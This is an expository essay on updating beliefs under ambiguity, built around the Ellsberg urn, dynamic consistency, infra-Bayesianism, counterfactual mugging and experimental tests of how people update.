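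*Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (Hill, 2019) proposes a rule under which an agent that receives new information keeps the conditional beliefs it is more confident in and gives up only those it is less confident in. Prior-by-prior and maximum likelihood updating are both special cases. Hill's rule also avoids the problems these two have when the agent starts from complete ignorance.

In *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, Suleymanov (2025) studies an agent that chooses by one benchmark prior but regards others as plausible. When evidence arrives, the agent finds the plausible priors under which that evidence was most likely, moves its benchmark to the one that requires the least change, and applies Bayes' rule. Suppose its benchmark in the 120-ball urn has 40 balls of each colour, and its plausible priors have between 30 and 50 red balls. If black pays 1.1 and red pays 1, the agent plans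 to bet on black, which has an expected payoff of 0.367, compared with 0.333 for red. After learning "not yellow", it moves its benchmark to the urn with 50 red balls and prefers red, which now has an expected payoff of 0.556, compared with 0.489 for black. The agent maximises expected utility at each stage, so its inconsistency comes entirely from how it revises the benchmark.

For maxmin agents, these rules avoid reversals on every bet only in special cases, such as when the credal set is rectangular for the evidence. In that case, every posterior comes from at least one prior that gives the evidence its highest probability, so discarding priors that give it a lower probability removes no posteriors. Maximum likelihood and threshold updating then give the same result as updating every prior.

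## The case for a single prior

Each response so far keeps the set of priors and gives up something else. An agent with a single prior avoids the problem. In the 120-ball urn, nothing the agent knows favours red over yellow, so the natural single prior expects 40 balls of each colour. Bets on black and red are then worth the same whether yellow pays 0 or 1, and this remains true after the agent learns that the ball drawn is not yellow. However, the agent gives up the typical preference for known odds.

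Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that an agent should give up ambiguity aversion. They say that if the Ellsberg choices are rational, then so is behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding free information or letting a sunk cost affect a later choice. They also complain that the "beliefs" in this literature come with no useful notion of updating, and so have little to do with what economists and game theorists mean by the word. Siniscalchi and several others replied in the same journal issue.

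### Sunk costs and unwanted information

The sunk-cost example carries over to the 120-ball urn. The agent can first pay a fee to raise the payoff on yellow from 0 to 1. It then hears whether the ball is yellow and, if it is not, names a colour. If the agent pays, its best plan is to name red, which is worth 2/3 minus the fee. If it doesn't pay, its best plan is to name black, which is worth 1/3. So at a fee of 0.30 it pays and, if it keeps to its plan, names red after "not yellow". At a fee of 0.35 it doesn't pay, and names black. By the time it names a colour, any fee has already been spent and yellow can no longer pay off.

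Siniscalchi replies that the fee only determines which plan is best at the start. If the fee were zero and we looked at the two branches separately, the agent would still bet on red in one and black in the other. The example therefore illustrates only the dependence on off-event payoffs that Hanany and Klibanoff openly accept, and calling that dependence a distortion of belief reflects a preference among models.

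Siniscalchi has the same taste, though, and offers a more damaging example. Suppose the agent knows that 40 balls are black and that at most 40 are red. If yellow pays 0, the best plan is to bet on black. Every prior supports that plan, so after "not yellow" the agent's probability for black ranges from 1/2 to 1. If yellow pays 1, betting on red ties for best, and only the urn with 40 balls of each colour supports it, so an agent with that plan ends up with a single posterior of 1/2. After the same message about the same urn, the agent faces ambiguity in one problem and none in the other. The example doesn't depend on the tie, because allowing slightly more than 40 red balls breaks it and still leaves a very narrow range of posteriors.

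This counts against goal-dependent updating but doesn't show that the agent should have a single prior. Siniscalchi's own agent updates every prior and gives up dynamic consistency instead, which leaves it open to the objection that it avoids information.

Siniscalchi again answers by pointing to the trade-off between information and commitment, which resembles the one between risk and return. Someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a sure 2 need not like risk, because the gamble also pays more on average. Testing whether an agent dislikes information would require offering it the same binding plan with and without the message, and the urn agent is indifferent between those. Information can even have a positive value that the lack of commitment cancels. Suppose that without the message the agent must choose between (1, 0, 1), worth 7/12, and (0, 1, 0), worth 1/4. Hearing whether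 the ball is yellow would also make (0, 1, 1) possible, worth 2/3, so an agent that could bind itself would pay up to 1/12 to hear. An agent that can't bind itself will back red after "not yellow", which gives it (1, 0, 1) again, so the message is worth nothing to it.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein don't think the agent can claim to have a commitment problem. A smoker who throws away his cigarettes is guarding against a craving that he can't reason away, whereas a set of priors is a mental construct that the agent can change if it dislikes the results. Siniscalchi replies that theorists should study only the preferences that an agent keeps after reflection, and that the agent has no reason to be ashamed of those. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it is less help to someone who is still deciding how to update and can see in advance that one policy will lead them to pay to avoid information.

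The critics also argue that people make the Ellsberg choices because they misapply a good habit to a fair urn. Outside the laboratory, the person offering a bet can often manipulate the odds, so it makes sense to be cautious when the odds are unknown. Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe that most subjects in so many experiments are making this mistake, and notes that some experiments try to control for it. The explanation also fits poorly with people such as Savage, who understood the urn and still wanted to keep their choices.

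### Elga's pair of bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga reaches a similar conclusion with an argument that involves no updating. He imagines an agent that is offered two bets in quick succession on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow.

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

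The agent cares only about money, knows that both offers are coming, and learns nothing about H in between. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga holds that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both. An agent with a single probability for H never refuses both, because it wants Bet A if the probability is below 60% and Bet B if it is above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of these conditions.

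If the agent's probability for H ranges from 10% to 80%, each bet has a positive expected value under some priors in that range and a negative one under others. If the agent may refuse any bet that has a negative expected value under at least one prior, it may refuse both. Elga considers several ways to rule this out.

One option is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, 45%. The agent would then value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. But anyone who thinks the evidence is too limited to justify an exact probability should also think it too limited to justify an exact price.

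Another proposal is that the agent's range of probabilities narrows when the agent acts. Refusing Bet A would remove every probability below 60%, and the agent would then accept Bet B. Elga objects that someone who put on a rain poncho would have to become confident of rain, although their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. This proposal closely resembles the first step of Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, which keeps only the priors that support the plan. Their agent narrows its range only when evidence arrives, but the plan still determines which posteriors remain, so much of Elga's objection applies to their rule too.

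The agent could instead leave its beliefs alone and plan to take Bet B if it refuses Bet A. Elga replies with an example in which Sally is offered Bet B in two situations, once after refusing Bet A and once on its own. The money at stake is the same both times, and money is all she cares about, so if she may refuse the bet in one situation, she may refuse it in the other. Elga thinks a rule against breaking plans for its own sake is about as plausible as a superstition.

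Elga originally counted Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule among those that let an agent refuse both bets. After Seidenfeld and others objected, he accepted in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that maxmin escapes the argument if the agent foresees its own choices. Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (2016) works through the calculation.

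| Earlier choice | Worst case if it takes Bet B | Worst case if it refuses Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted Bet A | $5 | −$5 |
| Refused Bet A | −$7.50 | $0 |

The agent will therefore take Bet B if it has taken Bet A, and refuse it otherwise. Looking ahead, it is choosing between a sure $5 and nothing, so it accepts both bets. Sally's case is no objection, because Bet A is still open when Bet B arrives, so the second bet hedges the first.

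Elga's remaining complaint is that a maxmin agent will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. Mahtani challenges the assumption of foresight, arguing that people with imprecise probabilities bet in unstable ways and so cannot rely on predictions of what they will do next. This seems a serious problem for people, whose probability ranges have no exact boundaries, but less serious for an agent that follows the maxmin rule with an exactly specified credal set, because that agent can calculate its next choice.

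### Where the prior comes from

Elga allows that two rational people could respond to the same evidence with different probabilities, as long as each is precise. That leaves open how either of them should arrive at a number. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) centre their reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein on this question in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*

Gilboa and colleagues imagine seeing a notice for a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites", two words they made up, and ask how probable it is that all cydophines are abordites. One could answer 50% to be neutral, or could just as well give a probability of 25% to each of four possibilities: the first class falls within the second, the second falls within the first, the two are disjoint, or they are logically independent. Any answer would be consistent, but the researchers think it is irrational to pick one arbitrarily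 and insist that it is the probability.

A more serious example from Gilboa and colleagues is a government deciding whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons, when experts disagree about how likely that is. If the best decision at a probability of 90% differs from the best decision at 20%, the government can hardly defend going to war by saying that it needed some number to satisfy Savage's axioms. It could instead keep the peace by default or reason from the worst case. Gilboa and colleagues admit that both policies have faults and that there may be no perfectly rational choice. Rationality demands both consistency and justification by evidence, and the two can conflict. Consistency alone is too weak, since someone who starts out assigning zero probability to smoking being harmful can obey every axiom and never learn otherwise.

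A set of priors doesn't remove the arbitrariness, however. The urn agent's evidence doesn't support a range of 30 to 50 red balls any more than it supports exactly 40. The full range of 0 to 80 does follow from the evidence, but it makes the agent extremely cautious. The urn is also an easy case for the single prior because red and yellow are symmetrical, and the war has no such symmetry.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, concedes more to the critics, agreeing that the literature has not shown the Ellsberg choices to be a rational response to ambiguity. But Nehring adds that the argument can be reversed, since if aversion to ambiguity is rational, the difficulties with updating may be real and economists may have to get used to them.

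Nehring's own proposal is to start from Bewley's incomplete preferences, update prior by prior, and then ask which choice an agent could endorse without arbitrarily favouring one prior. Nehring illustrates this with a version of Pascal's wager that has many jealous gods. A secular life is worth −10 if any god exists and 0 if none does. Following a faith is worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if another god does, and −1 if none does. With only one possible god, the believer finds faith attractive. With more than 20, and no evidence to separate them, choosing a faith at random is worse than a secular life whichever god exists, or if none does. Picking a particular faith would arbitrarily favour one god over the others, so Nehring's believer stays secular. The available options affect the believer's choice but not the updated priors.

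### A world that no hypothesis describes

Vanessa Kosoy's objection to the single prior concerns agents that, unlike those in these examples, cannot list the possibilities. A Bayesian learner's usual guarantees assume *realisability*, meaning that the learner's prior gives positive probability to the true environment. An agent that is part of its world can't meet this condition by describing the world in full, because the description would have to include the agent and all its hypotheses. Kosoy points out that the problem remains even if the agent is separate from its environment, since the environment may contain other agents at least as complex.

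A guessing game shows how much the guarantee depends on this assumption. In each round, the agent guesses whether the next bit in a sequence will be 0 or 1, always naming the one it thinks is more likely. Each time it is wrong, it gave the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so after n mistakes, its prior probability for all the bits seen so far is at most 1/2ⁿ. If it gave the true sequence a prior probability of 1/1,000, its prior probability for the bits seen so far can never fall below 1/1,000, so the agent makes at most nine mistakes, however long the game goes on. If the true sequence was not among its hypotheses, the proof gives no limit on the number of mistakes.

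*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* motivates its theory partly with a thought experiment called "Dutch-booking Bayesians". A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts even though together they guarantee a loss. The following game is a separate example of how a Bayesian can accept a Dutch book.

1. A bookmaker offers a bet on each bit. The agent wins 1.1 if it names the bit correctly, loses 1 if it doesn't, and may decline.
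2. The agent's hypotheses are that a coin of fixed but unknown bias produces the bits, with every bias equally likely at first. One side always has a probability of at least 1/2, so the agent always expects to gain at least 0.05 and never declines.
3. The bookmaker knows the agent's prior, works out which bit it will name, and produces the other one.
4. If the agent names 1 when the two are equally likely, the bits come out as 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the agent loses every round.

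After 100 rounds, the agent has lost 100. It has seen 50 of each bit and is about 96% sure that the coin's chance of producing a 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6, so it still expects to gain on the next bet. Adding the alternating sequence to its hypotheses would not help, because its guesses would change and the bookmaker would produce a different sequence. By the argument about mistakes, the agent cannot have given positive probability to a sequence on which it loses every round.

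A Bayesian can respond to this particular bookmaker, without modeling its reasoning, by adding the hypothesis that whatever the Bayesian bets on will lose. If it gives this hypothesis a prior probability of 1/1,000, it stops betting after six losses. But someone has to think of the hypothesis first, and a bookmaker that can also predict the agent after this change may find a subtler way to exploit it.

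Kosoy's remedy is to allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Suppose the bookmaker controls only the odd-numbered bits, while the even-numbered ones are 1 with probability 3/4. An agent can hold the hypothesis that the even bits follow this pattern and the odd bits could be anything. Because it plans for the worst case, it declines the odd rounds and bets on 1 in the even rounds, gaining an average of 0.575 per even round. A Bayesian that fitted one coin to the even bits and another to the odd bits would eventually gain as much on the even rounds, but would lose 1 on every odd round.

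If the true environment fits one of the agent's partial hypotheses, and the agent can learn which one, then in the long run it does at least as well as it could guarantee in the worst case under that hypothesis. Kosoy gives this general guarantee as the reason for using the worst case, since best-case reasoning gives no comparable guarantee. To also keep to its plans, the agent needs the infra-Bayesian update, which depends on its goals.

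Al-Najjar and Weinstein could accept much of this, because they agree that caution makes sense when someone can manipulate the odds, as the bookmaker does. The dispute is then partly about how often an agent's world resembles the bookmaker's game rather than a fair urn. Kosoy's guarantee also gets weaker as the hypotheses get vaguer. A vaguer hypothesis is more likely to be true, but "anything could happen" guarantees only what the agent gets by declining every bet. If all the partial hypotheses are false, the guarantee fails, just as the Bayesian one does.

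A single-prior agent still needs a way to notice that all its hypotheses are wrong. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, so the agent in the game settles on the coin that fits best and keeps losing. A statistician watching would see that 100 straight losses had a probability of at most 1/2¹⁰⁰ under the agent's own beliefs and would reject the model. The agent could make the same check, but it would need a rule for when to abandon its prior and what to replace it with, which the prior does not supply.

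## Should outcomes that can no longer happen affect belief?

An agent that holds a set of priors and keeps to its best plan still lets the payoff on yellow influence it after learning that the ball is not yellow. One could object that a payoff the agent can no longer receive is a bad reason to choose red over black, or that it is a bad reason to think red more likely. These objections need separate answers, because an agent could let such payoffs affect its choices without letting them affect its beliefs.

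### Hammond's argument from decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond has argued since the 1980s that payoffs from outcomes that can no longer happen should not affect choice. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, takes an example from Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because the difference in price seems trifling. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he would not spend that much on a radio for it. Hammond thinks a rational agent avoids results like this, which come from a foreseeable mistake rather than bad luck.

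Hammond turns this into two requirements on behaviour, which must hold in every finite decision tree.

- When the agent reaches a point in a tree, it behaves as it would if the tree had started there.
- What the agent ends up with depends only on the results it could have achieved, not on the shape of the tree.

Economists now usually call the first of these requirements "consequentialism", though Hammond originally used the name for the second. Hammond proves that an agent can meet both requirements exactly when its preferences are complete, are transitive, and satisfy both the independence axiom and a strict form of the sure-thing principle. Under further conditions, such as continuity, the agent then maximises expected utility with a single prior.

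An agent that makes the Ellsberg choices can meet the first requirement only by breaking the second. For example, if it always names black after "not yellow", it gets (1, 0, 1) when yellow pays 1, though it would choose (0, 1, 1) if offered the two acts directly.

The argument still applies to an agent that foresees its own choices, because it concerns what the agent does, not what it plans. Hammond regards inconsistent plans as irrelevant in themselves. An agent that correctly predicts it will name black still gets a different result from the one it would choose directly.

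### A treat, a coin and a promise to oneself

The economist Mark Machina replied in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) that Hammond's first requirement begs the question. Machina considers agents who care about how payoffs in different states combine. A theorist who drops the states that did not occur removes something these agents care about.

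Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. She tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat, so she should toss again. If she ignored the first toss, she would have to agree, and she would have to agree again after every later toss. Instead she tells Benjamin that he had his chance. On Machina's view, a risk that the agent has already borne is used up but still relevant.

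Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, discuss a similar case by the economist Peter Diamond. They suggest that people prefer a toss because a 50% chance of something can be worth more than half as much as getting it for certain. For example, if the value of a chance were the square root of its probability, two 50% chances would be worth about 1.41 in total, compared with 1 for giving one child the treat outright.

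They use the same idea to defend the Ellsberg choices. When yellow pays 1, someone who values chances in this way prefers to bet on red, because only that bet has a known chance of winning. The agent completes the bet when they choose red after learning that the ball is not yellow.

A consequentialist can accept what the mother does by describing the outcomes more fully. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her", so a second toss would not just repeat the first choice. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to describe outcomes this way. But if the description can include any fact about the past, Hammond's first requirement no longer rules anything out. The dispute is then about which facts about the past an agent can reasonably care about.

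Here the urn agent is in a weaker position than the mother. Benjamin really did have a fair chance, and that matters to how his mother treated him. The payoff on yellow benefits nobody once the ball turns out not to be yellow. The agent can still defend naming red if it values known chances for their own sake, but not if it cares only about what it ends up with. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) puts this distinction at the centre of the debate. If attitudes to uncertain prospects are among an agent's ends, a critic can't prove the agent irrational by showing that those attitudes lead to worse outcomes. The paper concludes that the main practical argument for separable preferences fails whether or not such attitudes count as ends.

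A mathematical result also limits Machina's approach. In *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*, Border and Segal (1994) show that an agent with differentiable preferences who is consistent in Machina's sense comes arbitrarily close to maximising expected utility after an event of low probability.

In the smooth model, if E was very unlikely, changing the payoffs on E barely changes a plan's value under any prior. The curve that represents the agent's ambiguity aversion is nearly straight over such a small range, so the agent averages its payoffs on E almost as an expected-utility maximiser would, though the weights it uses still depend on what the plan would have paid outside E. A maxmin agent can avoid this only if several priors give its plan the same lowest value. Every detailed life history is improbable, so a person who took account of every risk they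 had ever borne would now have almost no aversion to ambiguity. To keep that aversion, Machina's agent has to treat its decision problem as having started recently.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a different way of keeping to a plan, called *resolute choice*. Bradley and Stefánsson describe a resolute agent as one that commits to a plan at the start and then follows it in its later choices. Such an agent could update prior by prior, find that black now has the better worst case by 1/63, and still name red because that was the plan. Machina's agent has no such conflict between plan and preference, because it prefers red after the message. Hanany and Klibanoff describe their own rules as in the spirit of both McClennen's and Machina's approaches.

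According to Bradley and Stefánsson, most decision theorists think rationality requires sophisticated choice instead. A resolute agent seems to act against its present preference for the sake of a past one. But it carries out the plan it valued most in advance, which a sophisticated agent can do only by paying someone to hold it to the plan.

### Who ends up worse off in every state?

Critics of non-separable preferences often argue that agents with them can accept a series of trades that guarantees a loss. Gustafsson (2022) uses such "money pumps" to defend every axiom of expected utility theory. The simplest works on an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The agent starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays a small fee to trade B for A.

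In the urn example, an agent that updates prior by prior can suffer this kind of loss if it doesn't foresee its own choices. A sophisticated agent, which does foresee them, loses only in comparison with a plan it would not have carried out. An agent that keeps to its best plan can't suffer such a loss. If another available plan had paid more in every state, it would have had a higher expected utility under every prior, so its worst case would have been higher and the agent would have chosen it.

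The argument therefore supports keeping to plans, but not ignoring the payoff on yellow. To use it against a resolute agent, a critic has to assume that the agent ignores its history, as the agent in the simple pump does when it buys back what it started with. Machina and McClennen dispute that assumption.

### Whether the agent faces the same decision twice

Brian Hill's *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* questions whether the usual examples show an agent changing its mind. Hill imagines an investor in a company that is testing a drug. She has solid evidence that the chance of regular results is 1/3, but knows nothing more about the chances of good and bad ones, so regular, good and bad results correspond to black, red and yellow balls. The standard argument assumes that she expects to learn only whether the results are bad, but the company might instead publish everything or nothing.

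Suppose the urn agent thinks it will hear "yellow", "not yellow" or nothing. When yellow pays 1, it would bet on black after hearing "not yellow" and on red after hearing nothing. Its advance preference for red matches the second of these. Hill's version of dynamic consistency requires an advance preference only when all the later preferences the agent expects favor the same bet. Here they differ, so the agent satisfies it.

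In Hill's numerical example, the chance of hearing nothing is 2/3 and the chance of hearing "yellow" is between 1/12 and 1/6. When yellow pays 0, black is worth 5/18 and red is worth 0. When yellow pays 1, red is worth 19/36 and black is worth 14/36. The agent can therefore make the Ellsberg choices. But its probability for black now ranges from 5/18 to 17/36, so this version of the agent also no longer knows the one proportion it knew before.

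The 120-ball problem is harder for Hill because the agent knows it will hear exactly whether the ball is yellow. Hill proves that a consistent agent with this knowledge must have a rectangular credal set. A consistent agent that makes the Ellsberg choices must therefore expect some other pattern of messages. This result gives economists a new reason to use rectangular sets, but it doesn't help someone who believes what they were told about the messages and still wants to make the Ellsberg choices.

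Hill also denies that agents with sets of priors must avoid free information. In Hill's account, an agent's set of priors can change as soon as the agent agrees to listen, because the agent now expects different messages. Hill compares this with insurance, where the chance of damage can depend on which policy the owner buys. Hill proves that listening is at least as good as not listening in every decision problem exactly when the set the agent would hold after agreeing lies inside the set it would hold after refusing.

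Suppose the investor already expects to learn whether the results are regular, and someone offers to tell her whether they are bad.

- If she would get the new information as well, she will learn the exact result. Her probability for regular results stays at 1/3, and she is always willing to listen.
- If she would get it instead, her probability for regular results could be anything from 2/15 to 4/5. If she can bet on regular or good results, her worst-case value falls from 1/3 to 2/15, so she refuses.

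In the second case, Hill's explanation is convincing because the offer deprives her of information she would otherwise have had. The urn agent expects to learn nothing if it refuses. To meet Hill's condition, the set it holds after agreeing must be rectangular and must also fix the probability of black at exactly 1/3. If the probability of "not yellow" or the probability of black given "not yellow" could vary, some combination of the two would give black a different probability. So only a single prior meets both requirements. An agent that always welcomes the message must therefore become certain of the odds on red and yellow when it agrees to listen. Yet agreeing doesn't change the urn, unlike insurance, which may make an owner less careful.

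### A problem for the single prior as well

Payoffs in cases that did not happen can also matter to an agent with one prior. In *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent knows these rules, and the coin has landed tails.

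Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of zero, and paying costs $100. The payoff on heads doesn't cancel when the two policies are compared, because it depends on what the agent does on tails. Hanany and Klibanoff's consistency axiom doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to acts with the same payoffs outside the observed event.

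An infra-Bayesian agent can pay. It considers two hypotheses, that the predictor expected it to pay and that the predictor expected it to refuse. If its response would prove the prediction wrong, the agent assigns that branch the best outcome, here $10,000. The offset for heads is $5,000 under the first hypothesis and zero under the second.

| Response after tails | Predictor expected payment | Predictor expected refusal | Worst case |
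|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $4,950 | $5,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |

An agent with a single prior can also pay if it chooses a complete policy in advance and never reconsiders. If the predictor repeated the game many times, the agent would gain an average of $4,950 per round, so the policy would be easy to defend, but with a single toss, the agent that pays gets nothing in return.

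### Why a past self should have authority

When Kosoy and Appel presented infra-Bayesianism online in 2020, a reader raised this doubt about COPY and REVERSE HEADS. The reader changed one payoff so that saying "heads" after the coin lands heads pays 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS instead of nothing. Always saying "tails" is still the best plan, because its worst case is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for matching the coin. But once the coin lands heads, saying "heads" pays at least 0.1, while saying "tails" might pay nothing. The reader asked why the past self, who wants "tails", should be right and the present self wrong.

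Kosoy answered that one can ask the same about Bayes' rule. Priors are subjective, so why must an agent's present beliefs follow from its earlier ones? Kosoy cares about consistency for a practical reason. Someone who designs a learning algorithm judges it by guarantees stated in terms of its prior, and wants its later versions to act well by that standard. This leads to Bayes' rule for a single prior and the infra-Bayesian rule for a set of priors. Another reply was to ask the reader what they would do in counterfactual mugging, and whether they would pay beforehand for a device that forced them to hand over the $100.

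Kosoy is right that neither rule can be justified just by pointing to the past self. But a Bayesian needs only the prior and the evidence to update, while an infra-Bayesian agent also has to remember what yellow would have paid.

*Radical probabilism*, a view named by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, questions fixed update rules even for an agent with a single prior. It holds that an agent can rationally change its probabilities even when it has learned nothing for certain to which it could apply Bayes' rule. For example, someone might sleep on a problem and wake up with a firmer opinion, but be unable to name any new evidence. However, the agent must not be able to predict the change, because if it knew where its probability would end up, it should already have moved it there.

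Kosoy accepts that an agent can have reason to trust its future reasoning more than its current reasoning, and would handle this by counting the results of computations as evidence. The agent's beliefs about the outside world would then appear to break the rule, but its combined beliefs about the world and its computations would follow it. In a later exchange, a defender of radical probabilism replied that a theory of rational belief change shouldn't have to assume hidden evidence behind every change of mind.

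If radical probabilists are right, an agent has to stick to a plan only as long as it trusts the reasoning behind it. This does little to justify the urn agent's switch to black, because the agent has not thought of anything new and had already planned for the message it received.

### Belief or plan?

Even if payoffs on yellow may reasonably affect the agent's choice, it is unclear whether the posteriors that guide this choice are beliefs about the ball.

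Economists in Savage's tradition have a good reason to call these posteriors beliefs. An observer infers the agent's credal set from its choices before the evidence arrives, so it seems arbitrary to reject the same method afterwards. Hanany and Klibanoff treat the updated preference as the one that governs choice once the event has happened. If belief is whatever guides choice, the posteriors that represent this preference are the agent's beliefs.

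Someone who takes this view has to give up the idea that beliefs respond only to evidence. Neither Ann nor Ben can correct the other's opinion of the ball, because a concert ticket is the only reason they disagree. Ben's probability is also of no use to a friend who dislikes concerts.

The updated belief also depends on whether decisions are treated jointly or separately. Suppose the agent faces both versions of the urn problem together, with one ball deciding both bets and the payoffs added. Its best plan is to bet on black in one and red in the other, which pays exactly 1 whichever colour is drawn. After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, Hanany and Klibanoff's largest rule gives black a probability between 4/9 and 4/7. This range is wider than in either problem alone, although the ball and the evidence are the same.

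Alternatively, one can say that the agent's belief is its original credal set together with the evidence, and that the updated set is only a device for carrying out its plan. This view is natural in counterfactual mugging. An agent that pays $100 after tails still believes that the coin landed tails, and nobody would conclude from the payment that it gives heads some probability. A bet on red therefore need not show that the agent thinks red at least as likely as black. This view also fits Lim and Park's warning that a least favourable prior need not be what the decision-maker believes.

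In the infra-Bayesian update, before rescaling, the weights come from the urn and the evidence, and the value of the ticket affects only the offsets. Ann and Ben therefore have the same weights after learning that the ball is not yellow, but different offsets. For the priors with 30 and 50 red balls, Ann's offsets are about 0.10 and 0.06, and Ben's are about 0.31 and 0.19.

Another reader asked Kosoy whether a set of a-measures, as a whole, describes reality or merely rationalises behaviour. The reader imagined a sequence in which a fair coin produces the even-numbered bits and another agent, which seems to favour 1 slightly, produces the odd-numbered ones. A cautious bettor might make a small bet on 1 in an odd round, while someone with complete ambiguity about the odd bits would not bet. Sets of a-measures can represent a very wide range of cautious attitudes, and the reader worried that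 theorists were choosing the set to fit the behaviour, when the facts should determine it.

Kosoy replied that an ordinary credal set does represent a claim about reality, that the true distribution is in the set. An agent with such a set, whose utility is proportional to money, can always do best on a single bet by staking either everything or nothing. With other sets of a-measures, the best stake can be in between. Suppose yellow would have paid 0.5, and after learning "not yellow" the agent has 0.3 that it can stake at even odds on either colour. The infra-Bayesian agent stakes 0.2 on red, which raises its payoff on red to 0.5, the same as yellow would have paid. No range of probabilities for black and red would make 0.2 the only best stake.

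Kosoy suggested treating such sets as fuzzy properties of the true distribution. An ordinary credal set guarantees a minimum expected payoff only if it contains the true distribution, whereas with a fuzzy set the guaranteed minimum varies with the true distribution. Kosoy listed three kinds of set for which degrees of membership are formally defined. Two of them arise in the urn example, when yellow would have brought the worst or the best outcome. When yellow would have paid 1/2, the updated set is none of these kinds, so the reply doesn't resolve the reader's worry in that case.

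Treating the original credal set and the evidence together as the belief also has a drawback, because the agent's present beliefs and desires no longer explain what it does. If Ben believes that black has a probability between 4/9 and 4/7, he should back black under the maxmin rule, yet he backs red. We have to mention his plan to explain this, which makes him a resolute chooser in McClennen's sense. Someone with the same belief who doesn't feel bound by the plan backs black.

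This view also needs a way to identify the original belief. Gilboa and Schmeidler's method infers the credal set from choices, but on this view choices can stop reflecting beliefs once evidence arrives. The view's defenders must therefore explain why choices can be trusted to reflect beliefs before the evidence arrives. They could instead start from what the agent knows about the urn, but that knowledge doesn't single out the range of 30 to 50 red balls.

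## What people do when ambiguous information arrives

Several experimenters have tested whether people let payoffs they can no longer receive affect a later choice. They offered subjects real-money bets like those on the 120-ball urn and compared their choices with and without a message. Most subjects who avoid ambiguity behave more like an agent that updates prior by prior than like one that keeps to its plans. This pattern changes when the message may be false.

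### When the message rules out a colour

Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, recruited 90 people in Mannheim, nearly all students. Their urn was a quarter-size version of the 120-ball urn, with 10 balls of one colour and 20 of two others in unknown proportions. The colours are renamed here to match. Subjects made the two usual choices between black and red, then repeated both supposing that the ball was not yellow. Each winning bet paid €4, and each of the four questions had its own draw.

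Dominiak and colleagues dropped six subjects who reported no preference in at least one choice. The table classifies the other 84, and dashes mark combinations that the design makes impossible.

| Attitude to ambiguity | Satisfied both conditions | Only consequentialism | Only dynamic consistency | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse (46) | – | 35 | 6 | 5 |
| Neutral (32) | 21 | 3 | – | 8 |
| Seeking (6) | – | 6 | 0 | 0 |

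Only six of the 46 ambiguity-averse subjects kept to both of their earlier choices, as Hanany and Klibanoff's agent would. Of the 35 who named the same colour both times after "not yellow", 29 named black, which fits prior-by-prior updating, and six named red, which fits maximum likelihood. Among all subjects who were averse to ambiguity or sought it, 79% satisfied consequentialism and 12% satisfied dynamic consistency, compared with the 50% and 25% expected from random answers. Dominiak and colleagues' 2012 article reports the same pattern with slightly different figures.

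The experimenters weakened the test by redrawing any yellow ball in the last two questions until they got another color. Yellow could therefore never pay anything, and both questions offered the same chances of winning. A subject who understood this had no payoff on yellow to consider, so even Hanany and Klibanoff's agent would have named black both times.

The first two questions also asked for plain bets rather than plans for what to do after a message. Treating a plain bet as equivalent to such a plan assumes reduction. Epstein and Schneider's agent could use the original credal set for the plain bets and a rectangular set when it expects to hear about yellow. It would then make the same choices as the 29 subjects who named black, without breaking any plan.

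### When the message removes a hedge

In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity* (2021), Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues gave 157 subjects in Rotterdam a real message. A bag held 200 numbered cards, of which 66 were red and 134 were blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The odd and even cards had the same mix of colours. Each subject chose one winning colour in case the card drawn was odd and one in case it was even. The prize was €10, and a sealed envelope determined which of a subject's decisions counted.

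Naming red both times wins on 66 cards. Naming blue for odd and yellow for even wins on 67 cards whatever the proportions, because fewer blue cards means more yellow ones. The experimenters then announced whether the drawn card was odd or even, which removed this hedge, and let subjects choose a colour again. To test consequentialism, they compared this choice with a bet on a separate bag, for which they made no announcement.

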